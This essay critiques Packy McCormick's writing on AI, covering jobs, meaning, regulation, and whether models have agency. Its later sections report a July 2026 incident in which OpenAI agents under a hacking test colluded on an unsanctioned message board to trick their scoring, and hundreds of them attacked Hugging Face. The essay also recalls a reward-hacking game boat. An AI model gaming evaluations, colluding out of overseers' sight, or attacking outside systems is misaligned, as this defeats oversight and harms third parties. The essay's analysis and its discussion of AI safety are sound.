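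Clara Shih, a former Meta executive, told Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, that AI will soon take over the jobs at the first few levels of a career. Her forecast points to a gap in McCormick's account. He expects demand for people with the judgement to decide what is worth doing, but most people develop that judgement by spending some years on work that somebody else has chosen.

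Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a less reliable sign, because they could overstate or understate its effect on jobs. An executive may blame AI rather than admit that he hired too many people, and Shipper even calls AI layoffs a lie. But layoff counts also miss the jobs that can be lost when companies hire fewer beginners, since those jobs are never advertised.

Keeping a job is also not enough if AI makes the work worse. Merchant (2026) argues in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI has mostly made workers miserable rather than replacing tens of millions of them, and he cites a Glassdoor report in which workers were increasingly negative about it. McCormick's own experience is much happier. He told The OSVerse in February 2026 that an AI research assistant now does the chores while he thinks about what to write. But he chooses his own hours and subjects, while an employer may fill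 the time an employee saves with more work.

In the same conversation he accepted that the job market "can be tough for young people" and said that "the big important thing will be whether the benefits of all this diffuse". As an example of those benefits, he had just described the founder of the software company GitLab, who ran out of standard treatments for his cancer, paid for his own tests and experimental therapies around the world, and went into remission. McCormick hopes everyone will have access to that kind of medicine in perhaps twenty years.

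Induced demand doesn't guarantee that this happens, or that it happens quickly. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* describes an argument that if machines could do everything, wealth would go to the owners of capital, especially those who save and invest the most. People with only their labour to sell would depend on the owners' generosity or on taxes. McCormick therefore concedes more than he seems to in his remark about diffusion, because his 2023 case for superabundance doesn't explain how the gains would reach people whose work has lost its value.

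### From jobs to meaning

By January 2025 McCormick was more interested in what people are for than in how many jobs would survive. In Not Boring's *Most Human Wins* (2025), published the day after OpenAI announced a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, he argues that AI turns skills into cheap commodities, but not the people who have them. When something gets cheaper, whatever people combine it with becomes more valuable.

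McCormick's example is Albert Einstein, who in 1907 had the idea that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity but lacked the mathematics to turn it into a theory. In 1912 his old classmate Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the geometry he needed, and Einstein had completed general relativity by 1915. McCormick gave Einstein's idea to o1 pro, an OpenAI model that cost $200 a month, and it did the mathematics in a couple of minutes. He concludes that people with ideas like Einstein's become more valuable as help like Grossmann's gets cheaper.

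McCormick acknowledges that the demonstration is weak, because the model already had Grossmann's answer in its training data and seeing which geometry to use had itself taken a leap of intuition. The example is also less comforting than he intends, because far more people do work like Grossmann's than like Einstein's, and most do neither. He asks what is left if AI does Einstein's part next, and answers that economic life was always for the sake of new experiences, relationships and love, which people would still want for themselves. That may well be true, but he is no longer explaining how anyone will earn a living.

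In *Means & Meaning*, from the same year, he argues that technology can provide means but people have to make the meaning. McCormick later repeated its formula, in which total meaning equals the number of human hours multiplied by the percentage that people spend meaningfully. He says technology will increase the hours by letting more people live longer, but what happens to the percentage is an open question. If hours rise by 20% while the meaningful share drops from 50% to 40%, total meaning falls by 4%.

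A reader of Not Boring called the formula "a subjective, sublime statistic", which is about right, since nobody can measure the percentage. Because the formula gives a total, a much larger population of mostly bored people could score higher than a smaller, contented one.

McCormick took the worry further in May 2026, in the talk he published as *Riding the Leopard*. A reader had told him about her analysis of more than 200 science-fiction books, which looked at what people still lack once scarcity ends. In 59% of the books, they lacked meaning. McCormick also quotes Viktor Frankl, the psychiatrist and Holocaust survivor, who wrote that ever more people have the means to live but no meaning to live for. He asks whether abundance is bad, and suggests that greater means may make meaning harder to find. This is a considerable change from 2022, when he treated unhappiness amid plenty mostly as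 a mistake about the facts.

He proposes that people are here to add to the variety and richness of all experience. He suggests that each person is the universe experiencing itself from one point of view, drawing on Hindu scripture, Christian mystics, several physicists and a professor who took high doses of LSD 73 times. A copy of somebody else's life adds nothing new, so "differentiation is a moral obligation". He had made a commercial version of this point in 2025, arguing that the more AI-generated slop there is, the more people will value distinctive work.

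The commercial point is plausible, but he doesn't give enough support for the moral one. He bases it on Claude Shannon's information theory, in which a less predictable message carries more information. However, Shannon measured surprise, not worth, and by his measure a page of random letters carries more information than a page of Shakespeare. A cruel life can be as original as a kind one. And a nurse who does her job much as other good nurses do, and goes home to a fairly ordinary family, doesn't seem to have failed in any duty.

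## Why he doubts AI catastrophe and fears early regulation

McCormick's hopes for work and meaning assume that governments will let people build AI and that people will stay in control of it. He discussed regulation in *Narrative Tug-of-War* (November 2023) and the fear of losing control in *The Goldilocks Zone* (June 2024), both published in Not Boring.

### The tug-of-war

McCormick compares public debate to a tug-of-war. He tells readers to watch the knot in the middle of the rope, which stands for the Overton window, the range of policies that are politically acceptable at a given time. Each team pulls hard to move the knot its way, though it doesn't expect to win everyone over. A company might similarly show customers a $7,000 plan to make the $69 one look cheap.

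McCormick describes two teams in the AI debate. He calls one EA, after effective altruism, a movement to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, but he applies the name to anyone who thinks AI might well kill everybody. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in *Time* for shutting down the large computer clusters that train AI and for being willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The other team is e/acc, or effective accelerationism, which wants AI developed as fast as possible. His example is the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto listed "sustainability" and "risk management" among the names of enemy ideas. McCormick thinks both positions seem absurd in isolation but make room for moderate ones.

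McCormick thinks the contest between those who want to restrict AI and those who build it is unfair. The side that wants restrictions needs to win only once, because regulation is hard to undo and usually gets stricter, as he says it did with nuclear power. The builders have to keep resisting until their products prove useful and people find answers to the dangers. He grants that there are real concerns, but he sides with the builders and thinks bad regulation is a bigger risk than no regulation.

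The day before, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had published an essay with the kind of answer McCormick was hoping for. Buterin called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wanted people to keep building profitable things but to be much more selective about which ones. Andreessen and e/acc's pseudonymous co-founder both shared the essay, although Buterin disagreed with parts of e/acc, and McCormick took this as a hint that they cared more about a good solution than about their own. But sharing an essay takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of that. Keeping the debate open gives d/acc a chance, but somebody still has to pay for the defences and turn down the dangerous projects.

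### Mistakes that nobody can undo

McCormick compares bad regulation with none and leaves out good regulation. Suppose a new rule has a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good a year for 20 years, and a 60% chance of doing 10 units of harm a year. If lawmakers repeal bad rules after five years, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. If bad rules also last 20 years, it is 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 200 = −40. McCormick is therefore right to emphasize the ratchet, since it can determine whether a new rule is expected to do more good than harm.

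But the odds matter too. The investor David Sacks accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American office that licenses drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

A reader of McCormick's essay also reversed his ratchet argument, saying that one mistake by accelerationists, with one rogue AGI, would be enough to cause a catastrophe, while the people holding them back must succeed every year until researchers learn to make AI safe. I think the reader has the stronger argument, because extinction would be permanent, while a parliament can repeal a law, even if slowly.

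Another reader defended McCormick by asking how many people had died from ChatGPT. This reader accepted that airline pilots need licences because badly flown planes do so much damage, but objected that anyone could demand restrictions on anything by saying that it will be too late once the harm is visible. That's a fair worry, and answering it requires specific reasons why this technology could do irreversible harm, rather than more forceful advocacy.

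### Pulling opinion and giving evidence

A reader commenting on Not Boring objected that McCormick had turned a technical question into a political one. Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on facts that researchers can investigate, but the reader took McCormick to be saying that people should look at the two positions and assume the truth is in the middle. The reader added that the first people to worry about AI catastrophe were technology enthusiasts who hoped superintelligence would abolish death. McCormick had presented the disagreement as the latest dispute between people who want growth and people who don't, which is a poor description of those enthusiasts.

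McCormick says that solutions can emerge in the middle, which isn't quite saying that the middle is right. But the result of a tug-of-war depends on how hard each side pulls, not on which policy is best. If the best policy lies at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and two equal teams pull from the ends, the knot settles at 50. If one team then pulls harder, the knot moves, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

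McCormick does appeal to facts at one point, saying that doomers from Thomas Malthus to Paul Ehrlich keep being wrong. But Malthus and Ehrlich expected food to run out, while people who fear AI expect it to work extremely well, so the earlier failures are little evidence about the AI forecast.

His account also implies that extreme claims are less useful as evidence. If a campaigner is 90% likely to warn of extinction whether or not the danger is real, his warning gives a listener no reason to change her mind. If he is 90% likely to warn when the danger is real and 30% likely when it isn't, his warning should triple her odds that it is real. Exaggerating to sway the debate brings those two probabilities closer together. The same applies to people who promise that AI will save the world in order to hold off regulation, and McCormick says openly that he is on their side. Readers can still check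 the reasons anyone gives, but they shouldn't count how forcefully a claim is made as a reason to believe it.

Yudkowsky, for one, seems to have meant what he wrote. He brought up the airstrike as a way to enforce an international ban, which would be a strange thing to make up as a starting position in a negotiation.

### Where the knot went

The extremes of 2023 don't seem to have produced much synthesis. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they called for extreme actions the evidence didn't justify. He thinks a backlash was inevitable and that the issue became polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

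Hasty regulation didn't arrive either, at least in the United States. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* uses those dates to argue that governments are too slow. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws, and Amodei now says the risks are clear enough for binding rules. McCormick could call that a ratchet, but it could also be how a sensible government responds as it learns more about a danger. A writer at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is closer to McCormick's view and argues that policymakers are rushing.

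A new AI model seems to have done more than campaigners to move Washington toward government control of AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About a year later, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos, seemingly because officials worried about its hacking abilities reaching the wrong people. McCormick had feared that frightened people would persuade the government to take control. Here officials sought some control because of what a model could do, and they did so by asking a company, without setting a general rule. A draft order on self-regulation by AI developers later circulated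 in the White House but had stalled by late August 2026, Transformer's *Think people hate AI now?* reported.

### The curve and the comparison

In *The Goldilocks Zone*, McCormick argued that the worst danger from AI probably isn't real, which makes early regulation easier to oppose. He had listened to four hours of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had recently lost his job at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had just published *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon after.

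Aschenbrenner's measure was "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how models use it. He expected it to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold in three years, which would be a leap as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, so another such leap might produce something like a person with a PhD in any field.

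McCormick splits this kind of forecast into three steps, which he takes from a 2012 post by William Hertling. The forecaster calculates the yearly increase, extends the trend line, and then works out what the new numbers will make possible. In 1996, Hertling used modem speeds to predict streaming video in 2005, the year YouTube began. McCormick accepts Aschenbrenner's trend line, even if it requires clusters of chips costing $100 billion or more. He rejects the final step because he doesn't think GPT-4 is much like a high-schooler.

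To explain why, he invents Chad, a teenager who lies in bed while his parents play him all of human knowledge through little speakers. When the neighbours wake him, Chad can write a merger agreement or help develop a drug, and the town becomes the richest in history, but Chad himself wants nothing. Preschoolers, who can barely multiply, still make up games and know they want ice cream. Extra lessons make Chad cleverer but no less listless, much as a top physics student doesn't become the star quarterback by getting better at physics. McCormick concludes that knowledge and agency are separate curves and that AI is "not even on the agency curve".

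McCormick's story about Chad is a good warning against judging a whole mind by an exam result. But he made Chad listless from the start, so the story isn't evidence that more training would leave a real model listless. He based that claim mostly on his impression that GPT-4 was no more ambitious than GPT-2.

He also proposed a "Smell Test", which is whether an AI really seems human. McCormick says that the day before he published, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had used language models to score 71% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything a model has seen. McCormick added a note that no particular test could settle the matter. High test scores therefore don't count against his view, but critics also have no way to prove him wrong.

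### Oil and government

If he is right, AI ends up in a Goldilocks zone between a superintelligence that takes over and a bubble that bursts, and people get helpers that keep improving but don't want to replace them. McCormick therefore compares AI to oil, which people found, refined and then used to make suburbs and air travel possible. World oil demand rose more than five and a half times between 1949 and 1972, but he writes that better fuel made a car no more likely to drive itself.

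He concludes that governments should lock AI down if it is a god and promote it if it is oil. He agrees with Aschenbrenner that America must stay ahead of China but opposes nationalising AI to do it, because that would mean trusting the government with what may be the most powerful tool ever made. He also thinks that people who assumed a god was solving everything would stop pushing themselves and be no help when the models reached their limits.

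Oil is an odd example to use against nationalisation. Mexico nationalised its oil industry in 1938, Saudi Arabia later took over Aramco, and McCormick himself says countries must control their oil supply "by any means necessary". His worry about people losing their abilities is more interesting, but it applies just as well to people who rely on a private company's model.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to hope

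McCormick admits that he isn't an AI researcher, that people much smarter than he is may disagree, and that his conclusion is "a gut feeling".

McCormick gives some evidence for his doubts, though it is weak. The models he had used didn't ask their own questions. He also thought that OpenAI would not have agreed to put a version of its AI on every new iPhone if the company believed it was about to create a god. But he says that believing AI will become a god is nihilistic, and he worries that people who expect superintelligence will give up on bettering themselves or decide against having children. He may be right about the effect on them, and that would be a reason to be careful in how one talks about AI, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

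For McCormick in 2022, an optimist was someone who expected problems and trusted people to solve them. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, he instead expects the largest problem not to arise for a long time, because he thinks AI will continue to lack goals. Aschenbrenner had already criticized accelerationists who reason this way. In *V. Parting Thoughts* of Situational Awareness, he wrote that in trying to deny the risks "they deny AGI", leaving only "cool chatbots". That would be a bit unfair to McCormick, who expected AI to transform the economy and thought AGI would come some day through another approach. But he is hopeful partly because he doubts how far the current approach can go, and he will need a new argument if that doubt is mistaken.

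He ends by joking that this is an easy bet for him to make, because if AGI builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, nobody will be around to rub it in. The bet is easy only on his reputation. He concedes in the joke that everyone's life is at stake, and joking about it doesn't make losing any less likely.

### Originality in 2026

Much of the forecast came true. AI assistants became far more capable, and *Weekly Dose of Optimism #179* (McCormick, 2026) put new models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of that week's good news.

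His claim about originality has held up less well. He wrote in 2024 that he had seen no evidence AI would match people's creative spark any time soon, and that Chad could do a task only if somebody had already done something like it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field, though human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

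Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of writing out a solution so that a few spot checks will catch errors. She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Chad was supposed to write clearly but lack originality.

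In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof by Anthropic's models of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

McCormick can still point out that people posed these problems. Moshkovitz imagines mathematics becoming heavenly for anyone with creative ideas that AI can check and carry out, which is close to what McCormick hoped for. But in 2024 he also expected people to be "the one who deals with the new", and AI clearly did that when it came up with a new code for an old problem.

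In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is out of patience with people who keep asking for one more sign before they worry about AI. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved major mathematical problems and agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites.

### Whether borrowed goals count as agency

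The agents did that in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), who had also attempted the puzzles, summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research learned about it. OpenAI had given its agents a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some ended their own attempts early to gather information for the group.

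Chad waits for somebody to wake him. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes an exchange in which the journalist Ezra Klein was struck that in hundreds of thousands of messages the agents never asked the people at OpenAI whether they wanted any of this.

McCormick's defenders could answer that the agents still had no goals of their own, since people had told them to pass a test. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* described them as working backwards from "a not especially interesting goal". Another pointed out that the investigators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

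If agency requires goals that originate with the agent, these agents didn't have it, but then it's hard to see why preschoolers do, since they never chose to like ice cream. If agency means deciding what to do next and doing it unasked, the agents had plenty, because nobody assigned them the message board or the attack. McCormick conflated the two ideas when he wanted Chad to have his own desires and also to do things without anyone having to ask. For safety, what an agent will do on the way to its goal matters more than who gave it the goal.

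The computer scientist David Bau (2026) argues that AI cannot want things on people's behalf. A houseplant seeks the sun, but nobody consults it about urban planning, because it has no authority to decide what matters. That is a good reason for people to keep the big decisions, and McCormick would surely agree. But it offers little reassurance about safety, because something without that authority can still do damage, as ivy can to a wall.

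McCormick may have been right that knowledge alone would never turn into agency. But AI companies also trained models to keep working through long tasks, because customers would pay for it.

Nobody has fully explained the agents' goals yet. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model, and nearly all their data came from a single week. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated to find the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

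### Optimism with fear

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described something like this before it happened. In a talk published that October in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. Normally the child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find a real creature, and some people are spending a great deal of money to persuade others that it's just a tool.

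Clark calls himself a technological optimist, but he means that he expects AI to become extremely powerful, probably soon. He is also hopeful that people can learn to align it, or make it act as they intend, but deeply afraid that they won't. In his experience, AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, which is almost exactly what McCormick denied with his separate curves. Clark's favourite early example is a boat that OpenAI trained in 2016 to get a high score in a video game. It never finished the race, because it could score more by going in circles and hitting the same target, setting itself on fire in the process.

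Clark has a financial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, and McCormick had warned in 2024 that the labs might be competing to make the most extravagant claims. Clark's talk of a creature coming to life was also more vivid than his evidence justified, since he relied mainly on a new model seeming more aware of its situation. The events of July 2026 support him better than the evidence he had then. In February, Clark (2026) had predicted in *Import AI 443* that people would come across a hundred thousand "aliens" on the internet having conversations that humans couldn't follow, and he wanted translation agents to help people keep up.

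Clark asks for less regulation than his fear might suggest. In the talk, he wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, harm to children and misaligned systems, so that policies would be ready when a crisis came. This fits McCormick's 2022 definition of optimism rather well, because Clark expects serious trouble and wants people to learn enough to deal with it.

McCormick's views on risk and regulation seem to have changed little. He told The OSVerse in early 2026 that he probably had "a fairly uninformed view" of AI software and models because he had largely avoided a crowded subject. When O'Shaughnessy divided the world into an Empire, led by the World Economic Forum, and a Rebel Alliance that included Andreessen's venture firm, McCormick placed himself with the rebels. In March he appeared on a podcast about AI and law, in Lawfare's *In Defense of Optimism with Packy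 McCormick* (2026). The episode's summary lists the power of narratives, investing and policy among its subjects and mentions no change of mind. In May, in *Riding the Leopard*, he worried that abundance might leave people without meaning.

His most important change may be admitting that optimism made him underestimate bad actors in crypto. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, he had argued that "a good guy with an AI" would stop a bad guy who misused it. That argument is similarly optimistic, and it doesn't cover the agents of July 2026, because no bad actor had sent them.
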